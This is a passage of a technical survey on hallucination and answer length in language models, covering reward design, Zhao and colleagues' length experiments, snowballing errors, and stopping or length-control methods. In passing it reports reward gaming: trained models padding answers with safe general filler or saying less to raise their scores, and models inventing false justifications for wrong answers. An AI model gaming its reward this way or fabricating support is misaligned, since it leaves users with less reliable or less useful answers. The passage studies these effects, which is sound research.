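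| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (original) | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| | Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| | Adapted from Meta | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| | 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| | Soft combined | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| | Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

Training with the grounding-only reward almost doubled Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded answers, but it lowered coverage and halved the model's creative-writing win rate. Creative writing has no facts to check, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of saying less. The checklist-only reward produced the highest coverage for both models, but it cut Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded answers by more than half. Only the soft combined reward improved both models on every measure except claims per answer.

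The formulas show why the rewards differ. Suppose a model could raise its checklist score from 0.2 to 0.8 by writing a fuller answer with a higher risk of an unsupported sentence. Under the soft combined reward, the extra coverage adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Since G has a weight of 0.5, the fuller answer has a higher expected reward as long as the chance of a fully grounded answer falls by less than 48 percentage points. Under the reward adapted from Meta, going from 5 supported sentences to 20 adds 0.1 × log(21/6), or about 0.13, so the limit is only about 13 points. Under the grounding-only reward, any fall in that chance lowers the expected reward.

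The strict rewards affected the DeepSeek model more strongly. In early runs with the grounding-only reward, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but the finished model still made fewer than half as many claims as the original. They conjecture that strict rewards more easily overwrite the writing style of a model that learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

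The averages can mislead, because biographies written without the Wikipedia article were almost never fully grounded. Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded biographies in this setting fell from about 0.10 before training to almost zero after it with every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute these low scores to the models' limited knowledge of the people, which this training did not address.

But Qwen3-4B's coverage on the same test also fell with every reward, from about 0.39 to 0.05 or less, even when the reward measured only coverage. The paper does not explain this. The drop on this test accounts for about 70% of the decline in average coverage under the grounding-only reward. On the other three tests, average coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 with that reward and rose to 0.65 with the soft combined reward.

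Some of the DeepSeek figures are also inconsistent. Averaging the paper's detailed results for each test gives the reward adapted from Meta the numbers reported for the grounding-only reward, and vice versa, so the two rows may be swapped. The same calculation gives the soft combined model 0.45 for grounding and 0.44 for coverage. These corrections don't change the general pattern, in which both strict rewards cut coverage sharply and the soft combined reward improves on the original model.

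Coverage also partly measures what the models practised, because training and evaluation used the same kind of checklist and the same judging instructions. CL-bench and the creative-writing test provide more independent evidence. On CL-bench, Qwen3-4B gained only one percentage point with the soft combined reward.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

A checklist written by GPT-5.4 may include facts that a small model never learned. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can increase hallucination, and a reward for stating them could encourage guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by building each checklist from the model's own answers. The method, known as KLCF, comes from Baidu and prepares its materials before reinforcement learning starts:

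1. The base model, fresh from pretraining, answers each question eight times.
2. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a third checks each claim against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become the checklist for that question. It has about ten items on average.
4. Supported and refuted claims together train a "truthfulness" model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

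The main part of the reward is a weighted sum of three scores. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, but counting only the items the answer addresses. Truthfulness is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format and penalise excessive length.

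Because training involves no searches, each step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 when FActScore supplied the reward. The preparation took about 20 hours. The truthfulness model for the 14-billion-parameter version classified only 83% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

The next table shows how the weights affect Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions built from Wikipedia pages. Recall is R@K, as defined earlier, with K = 32 for LongWiki and K = 64 for LongFact. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the base model's.

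| Reward | LongWiki: recall | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | baseline |
| Checklist scores only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |
| All three scores | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |

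As with other precision rewards, training on the truthfulness score alone raised precision on LongWiki by 29 points and lowered recall by the same amount. On LongFact, recall rose slightly, but the judge rated the answers below the base model's. Training on the checklist score alone added detail but slightly lowered precision. Training on all three scores together improved precision and recall on both sets, although precision on LongFact rose by only two points. The win rates near 95% partly reflect longer answers, because the judge was told to consider comprehensiveness.

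Li and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative to KLCF on a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Using FActScore as the reward raised LongFact precision from 0.760 to 0.780, but recall barely changed, and the judge preferred the new answers only 30% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall from 0.403 to 0.652 and left precision about where it started, at 0.757. KLCF did slightly better, with recall of 0.668 and precision of 0.783. Rewarding the number of claims thus produced most of the gain in detail, much as Meta's detail term did.

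Li and colleagues deliberately designed KLCF so that it can't teach the model anything new. The reward encourages the model to state more of what it can already state correctly. KLCF can also inherit mistakes from the base model when the check against Wikipedia misses them.

### Why Meta's answers grew longer

In Chen and colleagues' published comparison, the model trained only for factual precision made 30.0 supported claims per answer, up from 23.5, although they write in their introduction that such a model learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Wang and colleagues' models lost detail when trained with the grounding-only reward, and Li and colleagues' model lost detail on LongWiki. None of these researchers tested why the results differ, but their methods suggest several possible reasons.

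Meta's formula is not quite a pure precision reward. Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, and the model considers adding one more that has probability q of being supported. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{F+q}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

Under ordinary precision, adding a claim to a flawless answer cannot raise the score. Under Meta's version, adding a claim to a flawless one-claim answer raises the expected score if the new claim is more than 50% likely to be true. The threshold rises to 80% for an answer with four claims and 90% for one with nine. An empty answer scores zero. The formula therefore discourages very short answers but has little effect on answers that already contain twenty or thirty claims, the usual range here.

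Partial credit probably matters more at that length. If one claim in thirty is false, a model loses about three percentage points under Meta's reward and the entire accuracy point under an all-or-nothing rule. In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues rewarded the share of supported claims and found slightly higher claim accuracy than with the all-or-nothing version, but they do not report whether the answers became longer. Partial credit can't be the whole explanation either, because KLCF's truthfulness score is also an average over claims, and recall on LongWiki still fell.

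The judges also had different evidence. VeriScore searches the web, so it can confirm any well-known fact, even one barely related to the question. In 2025, Wang and colleagues told their judge to ignore world knowledge and mark a sentence as unsupported unless the supplied documents clearly backed it. Under Meta's reward, a model can raise its precision by adding safe general facts. Under the stricter rule, those facts may be marked as unsupported, so leaving claims out is an easier way to raise the score. This explanation fits both the fall in the win rate of Meta's precision-only model to 43.5% and the filler that Amatya and colleagues found.

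Before reinforcement learning, Meta used supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers, which reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Almost half of the later rise to 30.0 therefore only brought the count back to its earlier level. The instructions for writing those answers were also to include as many specific details as possible, which may have left the model inclined to add facts once the reward allowed it.

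## Do shorter answers contain fewer false statements?

Some of the trained models made fewer false claims partly because they wrote less. A developer could try to get the same effect without training by asking for shorter answers. Whether this works depends on whether one measures the number of false claims or their share of all claims. A shorter answer usually contains fewer false claims because it contains fewer claims overall, and then the reader loses true claims in the same proportion. The share of false claims may also fall, which would mean that the model has left out its least reliable material.

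### One model at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues used BAFE, their fact-checker, to measure how this share changes with length. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people of varying fame and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the prompt's length instruction, which asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model always output the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

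Factual precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The share of false claims rose by more than half in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% in the biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects.

Some of the drop may come from the checker. BAFE's verdicts differed from those of human raters on about 11% of claims, which is more than the difference between short and long biographies. This wouldn't explain the drop if BAFE made the same mistakes at every length. But longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, and a single web search is more likely to miss the evidence for an obscure true claim than for a well-known one.

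### Fewer claims or better claims?

The effect on the number of false claims is much larger. If we assume that GPT-4o makes 10 claims per 100 words at every length, we can easily convert the published precision figures into counts.

| | 100 words | 500 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: false claims | 0.55 | 4.75 | 4.20 |
| Biographies: true claims | 9.45 | 45.25 | 35.80 |
| Other subjects: false claims | 0.19 | 1.55 | 1.36 |
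| Other subjects: true claims | 9.81 | 48.45 | 38.64 |

The short biography contains 4.2 fewer false claims and 35.8 fewer true ones, so it loses between eight and nine true claims for every false claim avoided. For the other subjects, where GPT-4o was more accurate to begin with, shortening the answer loses about 28 true claims for every false one avoided.

To see how much of the gain comes from better claims, let N be the number of claims and e the share that are false, with L for the long answer and S for the short one. Then

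$$N_Le_L-N_Se_S=(N_L-N_S)\,e_L+N_S\,(e_L-e_S)$$

For the biographies, the first term is 40 × 0.095 = 3.8 and the second is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so about nine tenths of the reduction comes from making fewer claims. Deleting 40 of the 50 claims at random would also have removed 3.8 false claims on average.

The split between length and error rate depends on which is counted first. If the lower error rate is counted first, while the answer still has 50 claims, it removes 2.0 false claims, and the cut in length then removes 2.2. Either order is valid, but counting length first suits someone deciding whether to shorten a 500-word answer, because it compares the shorter answer with a random cut of the longer one.

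Assuming 15 claims per 100 words instead would make every number in the table 50% larger but leave the proportions the same. The proportions would change if the model fit more claims into each sentence when told to be brief, and the reader would then lose fewer true claims.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

If one false claim leads a model into others, stopping an answer early could prevent errors that would otherwise multiply. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for every unsupported claim, and calculated the autocorrelation:

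$$r_k=\frac{d_1d_{1+k}+d_2d_{2+k}+\dots+d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_N^2}$$

Here $d_t$ is the value for claim t minus the average value for that biography, and N is the number of claims. The coefficient $r_k$ is positive if false claims occur k places apart more often than they would by chance.

The coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims (k = 1) and close to zero from k = 2 to k = 8. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with coefficients of about 0.10 and 0.18 for neighbouring claims.

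A coefficient of 0.1 is weak, but if 9% of claims are false overall, it implies that a claim is false about 18% of the time after a false one and 8% of the time after a true one. Part of this difference probably arises because a fact-checker splits one sentence into several claims, rather than because errors spread. A single invented film can produce a false title, date and role in a row.

In the other test, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of a biography written by GPT-4o, made a detail in it false, and had the model continue from both the original and the altered sentence. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

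| Opening | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening had almost no effect on the rest of the biography, which was slightly shorter, at 58.6 claims instead of 60.4, and slightly more accurate. This is good evidence that errors don't accumulate through a biography, but the test is weak if the Ford example is typical, because very little in an actor's career depends on his exact date of birth. An opening that called him a surgeon would have been a stronger test.

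Errors spread when later claims depend on earlier ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" in their first token, before writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%.

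After giving a wrong answer, the models made up support for it. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models usually had the relevant knowledge.

A shorter answer would have removed the false multiplication but left the wrong "No". Answers became longer and more accurate when Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. The models then made no mistakes on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. About 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

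The two studies are compatible. Most claims in a biography stand alone, so a wrong birthday need not lead to a wrong list of films, whereas a justification has to agree with the verdict before it. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, and tested models from 2023. They suspected that snowballing occurs in open-ended writing more generally, but did not test this. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is slight for biographies.

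### Does a long text make the next sentence worse?

A model processes everything it has already written to generate each new token. A long answer might therefore become less accurate just because there is more text to process, whatever the added text is about.

Zhao and colleagues separated these two things by asking for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early or personal life in 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in 200 words, and they scored only this part. If a longer preceding text caused more errors, the career section should have become less accurate as the first part grew.

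The career section was about as precise after a long account as after a short one. Averaged over three runs, its precision was 92.50% after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. It was 92.49% after about 150 words on personal life and 92.79% after about 450. The result is convincing for ordinary answers, but 500 words is short for a language model, and the experiment can't rule out problems in a report of 20,000 words.

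### Does the model run out of facts?

The remaining explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion", is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first, so a longer answer on the same subject has to include less reliable details.

One experiment tested this by keeping each answer at about 400 words and changing how many topics it covered. In one setting, GPT-4o wrote two separate 400-word answers about a person, one on their early life and one on their career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics, with 200 words on each topic, and the second answer reversed their order. Each setting therefore produced 800 words per person, divided equally between the topics.

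The answers with two topics were more precise for every pair, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.27% against 86.02%, and for early life and personal life it was 85.35% against 82.49%.

This shows that the number of words requested per topic matters even when total length stays the same. Together with the career test, it is strong evidence that total length is not what lowers precision in GPT-4o's biographies. The size of the effect is also plausible, since it is similar to the four-point fall between 100 and 500 words.

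This result is weaker evidence that the model had run out of facts it knew. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly examine what GPT-4o knew about each person and had to infer it from the answers. A 400-word account of someone's early life may also contain more specific claims, such as exact dates and school names, which are easier to get wrong and harder for BAFE to confirm. The two-topic setting also has an advantage because the model wrote about each topic twice in 200 words, so it could get credit both times for the same well-known facts.

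One of the published examples fits the explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he took the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues count as an error. The model gave a different date when it wrote less, so the error doesn't look like a gap in its knowledge.

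The model's accuracy seems to drop after an unusually reliable opening and then stay fairly constant. At 10 claims per 100 words, the 200-word biographies contain 1.56 false claims, about one more than the 100-word ones, and the 500-word biographies contain another 3.19. So roughly 10% of the claims added between 100 and 200 words are false, compared with 11% of those added between 200 and 500. If the model were gradually running out of reliable facts, the later additions should be clearly less accurate. The 97% precision of the original first sentences also suggests that the opening is unusually reliable. The percentages for added claims are rough because the longer biographies are not simply the shorter ones with more text at the end.

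However, the topic made a large difference, as we would expect from exhaustion. Precision was 82.5% in 400-word answers about early or personal life, but 90.5% in 500-word general biographies. For many people, less is recorded about their childhood than about their work, and a general biography lets the model choose what to include.

The paper concludes that facts exhaustion is the primary cause. It is the best supported of the three explanations, but the last test is too narrow to establish that conclusion, because it covers only one model, one kind of text and three pairs drawn from the same three topics. A more direct test would be to ask the model about each claim separately, many times, and check whether the claims that appear only in long answers are the ones it gets wrong.

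### Evidence from other models

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, came close to that test. They divided biographies into five parts by position and compared the claims in each. In 183 ChatGPT biographies that people had already fact-checked, later sentences contained more unsupported claims and fewer supported ones. FActScore precision was also highest at the start of biographies by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models.

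For the two Mistral models, precision hardly changed from beginning to end, but the number of unsupported claims rose considerably, which can happen when later parts contain more claims.

Tu and colleagues also turned each claim into a question and answer, and asked the model that had written it whether the answer was true, false or "none of the above". With the third option available, ChatGPT no longer accepted many true claims that it had accepted in a plain true-or-false test. This happened more often for claims from later in the biography, which fits the idea that a model starts with the claims it is most confident about. But for the newer models, these self-assessments changed little with position, while unsupported claims still became more common towards the end.

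Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 relevant Wikipedia passages greatly reduced unsupported claims, but these claims still became more common towards the end of the text. Tu and colleagues suggest that earlier errors led to later ones. Their experiment did not isolate this effect, and Zhao and colleagues' results with altered openings are evidence against it, at least for GPT-4o. A model given the right passages should not run short of facts either, so neither explanation accounts for this result very well.

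Even if the last fifth of a long answer is its least accurate part, a shorter answer will not necessarily be more accurate, because a model asked for one writes a new text with its own ending instead of cutting the end off the long one.

This distinction matters for *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which Zhao and colleagues cite as contrary evidence. The study concerns models that describe pictures, and a hallucination here is a described object that is not in the picture. Across 5,000 pictures, hallucinated objects clustered towards the end of both short and long descriptions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that joining several short descriptions would not necessarily produce a better long one.

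This is only weak evidence against an effect of length. The short descriptions came from other models, such as BLIP2, so length was not the only thing that changed. The measure was the position of invented objects in a description, which is a poor guide to their number. The model can also still refer to the picture however much it writes. Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to revise doubtful and late objects by looking at the picture again. In the later part of LLaVA's descriptions, this reduced the proportion of objects that were invented from 33% to 14%.

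### Length as a warning sign

If long answers contain more errors, a program might use length to flag answers that are probably wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on short factual questions from three public datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was right. The table shows how often each method rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing would score 0.50.

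| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the ten | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Semantic entropy, one of the better-known ways to detect hallucinations, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Surprisingly, counting tokens worked nearly as well, although the models saw five examples of concise answers before each question.

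The correlation between length and error does not show that shortening an answer would correct it. The answers being compared are to different questions, and a hard question can make an answer both longer and wrong. For example, a model that is unsure who the mother of Afonso II was may name the wrong queen and add two sentences of background. Deleting the background would not correct the name. The correlation might shrink or vanish in an experiment that changed only length.

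The judge's labels also group refusals with hallucinations, and a polite refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. Some of the long "hallucinations" may therefore have been honest statements that the model did not know, and shortening those would not improve accuracy.

Length is also informative partly because the model chooses it. The paper reports that the models frequently ignored instructions to be brief. If a model tends to ramble when it is uncertain, rambling is a useful sign of uncertainty. A strict limit would remove that sign by making every answer short, but the model would still be uncertain.

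Scoring methods can also exaggerate the link. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Under the usual threshold, it counted answers of more than 100 tokens as hallucinations whether or not they were right. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised the apparent success of hallucination detection on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. The results in the table avoid this particular fault because they rely on GPT-4o-mini's judgements rather than ROUGE.

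### Figures for newer models

OpenAI has published figures that allow the same calculation for real ChatGPT conversations, but they compare models rather than answer lengths. The figures below come from its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models that could search the web. The number of wrong claims per answer is calculated from the other two columns.

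| Model | Share of claims that are wrong | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Answers from gpt-5-thinking contained on average about 0.8 fewer wrong claims than answers from o3, and only half a correct claim fewer. By the method used for the biographies, a fifth of the reduction in wrong claims came from making fewer claims overall. That share was a little over two fifths between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, and nine tenths in the biographies. Using a more accurate model therefore avoids errors with a far smaller loss of correct claims than shortening the same model's answers.

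When a new model writes more, its answers can contain errors almost as often as before, even if its individual claims are more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, compares it with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

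Suppose the share of false claims falls by 23%, from 5% to 3.85%, while the number of claims per answer rises from 10 to 12.5. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one error falls only from 40% to 39%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an August update, gives results both per claim and per answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts. On HealthBench, a separate test of health questions, its answers were about a fifth shorter, at 1,514 characters against 1,922. Shorter answers are unlikely to explain most of Sol's improvement, because a fivefold cut in the length of GPT-4o's biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study lowered the share of false claims by only about 42%.

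For HealthBench, OpenAI varied length more directly by running several models at different settings for how much they write. It used the results to correct scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. The correction subtracts about three points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It does not measure how many of the claims in the extra text are false.

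## How can output be limited, and what does each method do?

Limiting output is most useful when the removed text is mostly false. To do better than deleting claims at random, a method needs information about which claims are false, such as where they tend to occur in an answer or how confident the model is in each one. Methods range from crude ones that use no such information to selective ones that score every claim.

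### Token caps and word targets

A token cap is a setting in the software that runs the model. It stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, such as 200, even in the middle of a sentence. The cap doesn't change the text before the cut, so the reader gets the beginning of the answer the model would have written without it. A cap cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, so it does better than random deletion only if false claims are more common late in the answer, as Tu and colleagues found in biographies.

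A word target is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer in about 100 words", so the model can plan for it from the start by leaving out a topic, dropping details or shortening the ending. The model seems to choose fairly well what to omit, since GPT-4o's biographies were slightly more precise at 100 words than at 500. But the instruction concerns only length, so the model may drop a claim because it is minor, not because it is doubtful.

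Models also follow word targets only roughly, because they count poorly. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 counts ten words in a seven-word sentence. It gets the number right only after the user suggests counting them one by one.

### Training a model to track its length

Hansel, a method from Samsung Research, gives the model a countdown by inserting hidden markers into the fine-tuning examples to show how many words remain. In a 25-word news summary with a stride of ten words, markers appear when 25, 20, 10 and 0 words remain. After training, the user sets the length with the first marker, and the model produces the later ones as it writes.

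A model trained in this way sometimes stopped mid-sentence when the countdown reached zero. One reply about hotels ended with the stray word "Any?". Song, Lee and Ko therefore made the countdown reach zero one word early in a fifth of the training examples, which taught the model to finish its sentence.

The Hansel paper compares its method with ordinary fine-tuning in which each prompt includes the target length. The table gives the average length error, in words, for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. "Usual length" means the length of the reference answer.

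| Task | Usual length: target in prompt | Usual length: Hansel | 130 words: target in prompt | 130 words: Hansel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 0.24 | 0.09 | 18.51 | 2.07 |
| Travel and booking enquiries | 0.11 | 0.05 | 23.85 | 7.47 |
| BBC news summaries | 0.47 | 0.26 | 10.37 | 1.02 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 1.56 | 0.39 | 7.38 | 1.00 |

Putting the target length in the prompt and using Hansel both worked well at lengths similar to those in the training examples, but Hansel was far more accurate when the target was much longer. About 15 of every 10,000 answers repeated endlessly with the target in the prompt, and none did with Hansel.

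Song, Lee and Ko did not test whether Hansel makes answers more factual. They measured overlap with reference answers and had GPT-4 rate quality. Whether a summary agreed with its article was only one of the four qualities rated, and the overall scores hardly changed. The model uses the countdown to judge how much to write, but the countdown contains no information about what is true.

### Stopping when an answer starts to go wrong

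If a model tends to state true things first and false things later, software could try to detect the change and stop there. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, call this change "semantic drift". To measure it, they label each claim in a text as supported or not and look for the point that best separates the two kinds:

$$\text{SD}=\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right]$$

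N is the number of claims, and $s_i$ is 1 if claim i is supported and 0 if it is not. The first term in the brackets is the share of true claims among the first k, and the second is the share of false claims among the rest. In the paper's example, the best split comes after eight claims. 88% of the claims before the split are true and 78% of those after it are false, so the drift score is 0.83. A text with all its true claims before its false ones would score 1.

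Llama 2 70B's biographies of 500 people scored 0.78 on average. In the one about Queen Suthida of Thailand, the model writes that she is a former flight attendant, then adds former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

Spataru and colleagues expect a score of around 0.5 when true and false claims are mixed, but this is too low because the formula picks the best of many possible splits. For example, four claims that alternate between true and false, starting with a true one, score 0.83 if the split may come after a single claim. However, the researchers set a minimum number of claims on each side of the split and checked how often a random reordering would score as high. By that test, the drift was statistically significant in a little over 40% of the biographies.

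They tried two practical stopping rules. The simpler one uses the end marker, a special token that a model produces to finish its answer. The software ends the answer as soon as this token is among the five or ten most probable next tokens, even if the model would have continued.

The other rule uses inconsistency to decide where to cut the text. The model writes three more biographies of the same person, and the software compares each sentence of the original with the most similar sentence in each of the others. A sentence that resembles nothing in the other versions gets a high inconsistency score. The software cuts the text before the first sentence whose score exceeds the opening sentence's by more than a set percentage. Inconsistency scores had a moderate negative correlation with accuracy (−0.41), while measures based on the model's token probabilities had little correlation with accuracy.

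The next table compares these rules with the original biographies, which ended at a token cap. The last row shows the hypothetical result of stopping exactly at the drift point, which the software can't find without checking the facts. The counts of true and false claims follow from the number of claims and the precision.

| Stopping rule | Claims | Factual precision | True claims | False claims |
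|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap only | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| End marker in the top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| End marker in the top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Inconsistency up by 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Inconsistency up by 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Inconsistency up by 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |

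The inconsistency rule works better than the rule based on the top five tokens. With a limit of 50%, it kept more true claims and fewer false ones in biographies of about the same length. It removed 20.0 false claims and 10.5 true ones per biography, whereas deleting the same number at random would have removed 16.9 false and 13.6 true. The rule therefore separates true claims from false ones somewhat better than chance, but part of that advantage may come from keeping the beginning of each biography. A plain cap at 13 claims would have settled this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

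Even stopping at the ideal point removes 58% of the true claims along with 92% of the false ones, because some true claims come after the drift point. Any method that only shortens an answer from the end has this problem.

Spataru and colleagues also had the model write five versions of each sentence and keep the most consistent one. Without early stopping, this raised precision to 53.3%, with about two more true claims and five or six fewer false ones per biography. They estimated that it needed roughly forty times as much computation. The inconsistency rule needed about eight times as much, while the end-marker rule halved the computation.

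The results were less clear outside biographies. On 5,000 general Wikipedia subjects, the end-marker rule shortened the average text from 223 tokens to 60. Agreement with the real article rose from 30.9 to 36.6 on a measure based on questions and answers. But it fell on two measures that compare extracted facts, from 19.5 to 12.7 on one and from 10.6 to 6.1 on the other. Writing several versions of each sentence improved all three scores.

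### Training a model to end sooner

A developer can also train the model to choose a better stopping point itself. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) did this in *Less is More* with models that describe pictures. Such models learn from long descriptions that mention small or easily confused objects, some of which the model cannot make out. If the model is about to end after describing everything it can see, but the training description continues, ordinary training makes the end marker less probable. After many such examples, the model learns to keep writing about things it cannot see, much as fine-tuning on unknown facts can teach a text model to guess.

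The researchers changed how training calculates the probability of the correct next token. Wherever the training description continues, they leave the end marker out of the calculation:

$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\neq\text{end}}e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token j, and y is the correct next token. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to ending, 30% to the correct next word and 30% to all other words together. Ordinary training raises the correct word's 30% partly by lowering the 40% for ending. The new formula leaves out ending, so the correct word has a probability of 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and training raises it only by lowering the probability of the other words. Where the description does end, training works as usual. Training can therefore strengthen the model's tendency to stop but no longer directly weakens it.

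This helps only if the model's tendency to stop depends on its input. Yue and colleagues tested this by altering the input to LLaVA-1.5 7B. The end marker became more probable when they blurred the picture with noise, and less probable when they added a second picture or hid the first 30 tokens of the description. This suggests that the model compares the text so far with the information it extracts from the picture.

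They then trained four models and had each describe 500 pictures. The table gives results before and after training.

| Model | Words per description | Descriptions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
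| LLaVA 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 7B improved the most. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by over a quarter, so it dropped a larger proportion of invented objects than of real ones. For the older LLaVA 7B, that share barely changed and the model mentioned considerably fewer real objects, so its descriptions contained fewer errors mainly because they were shorter.

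With LLaVA-1.5 7B, Yue and colleagues also tried keeping only the first part of each description and making the end marker more likely during generation. Both methods reduced hallucinations, but they either removed fewer hallucinations or left out more real objects than the new training did. More training with the ordinary formula left hallucinations at about their original level, so the improvement came from the changed formula, not the extra training.

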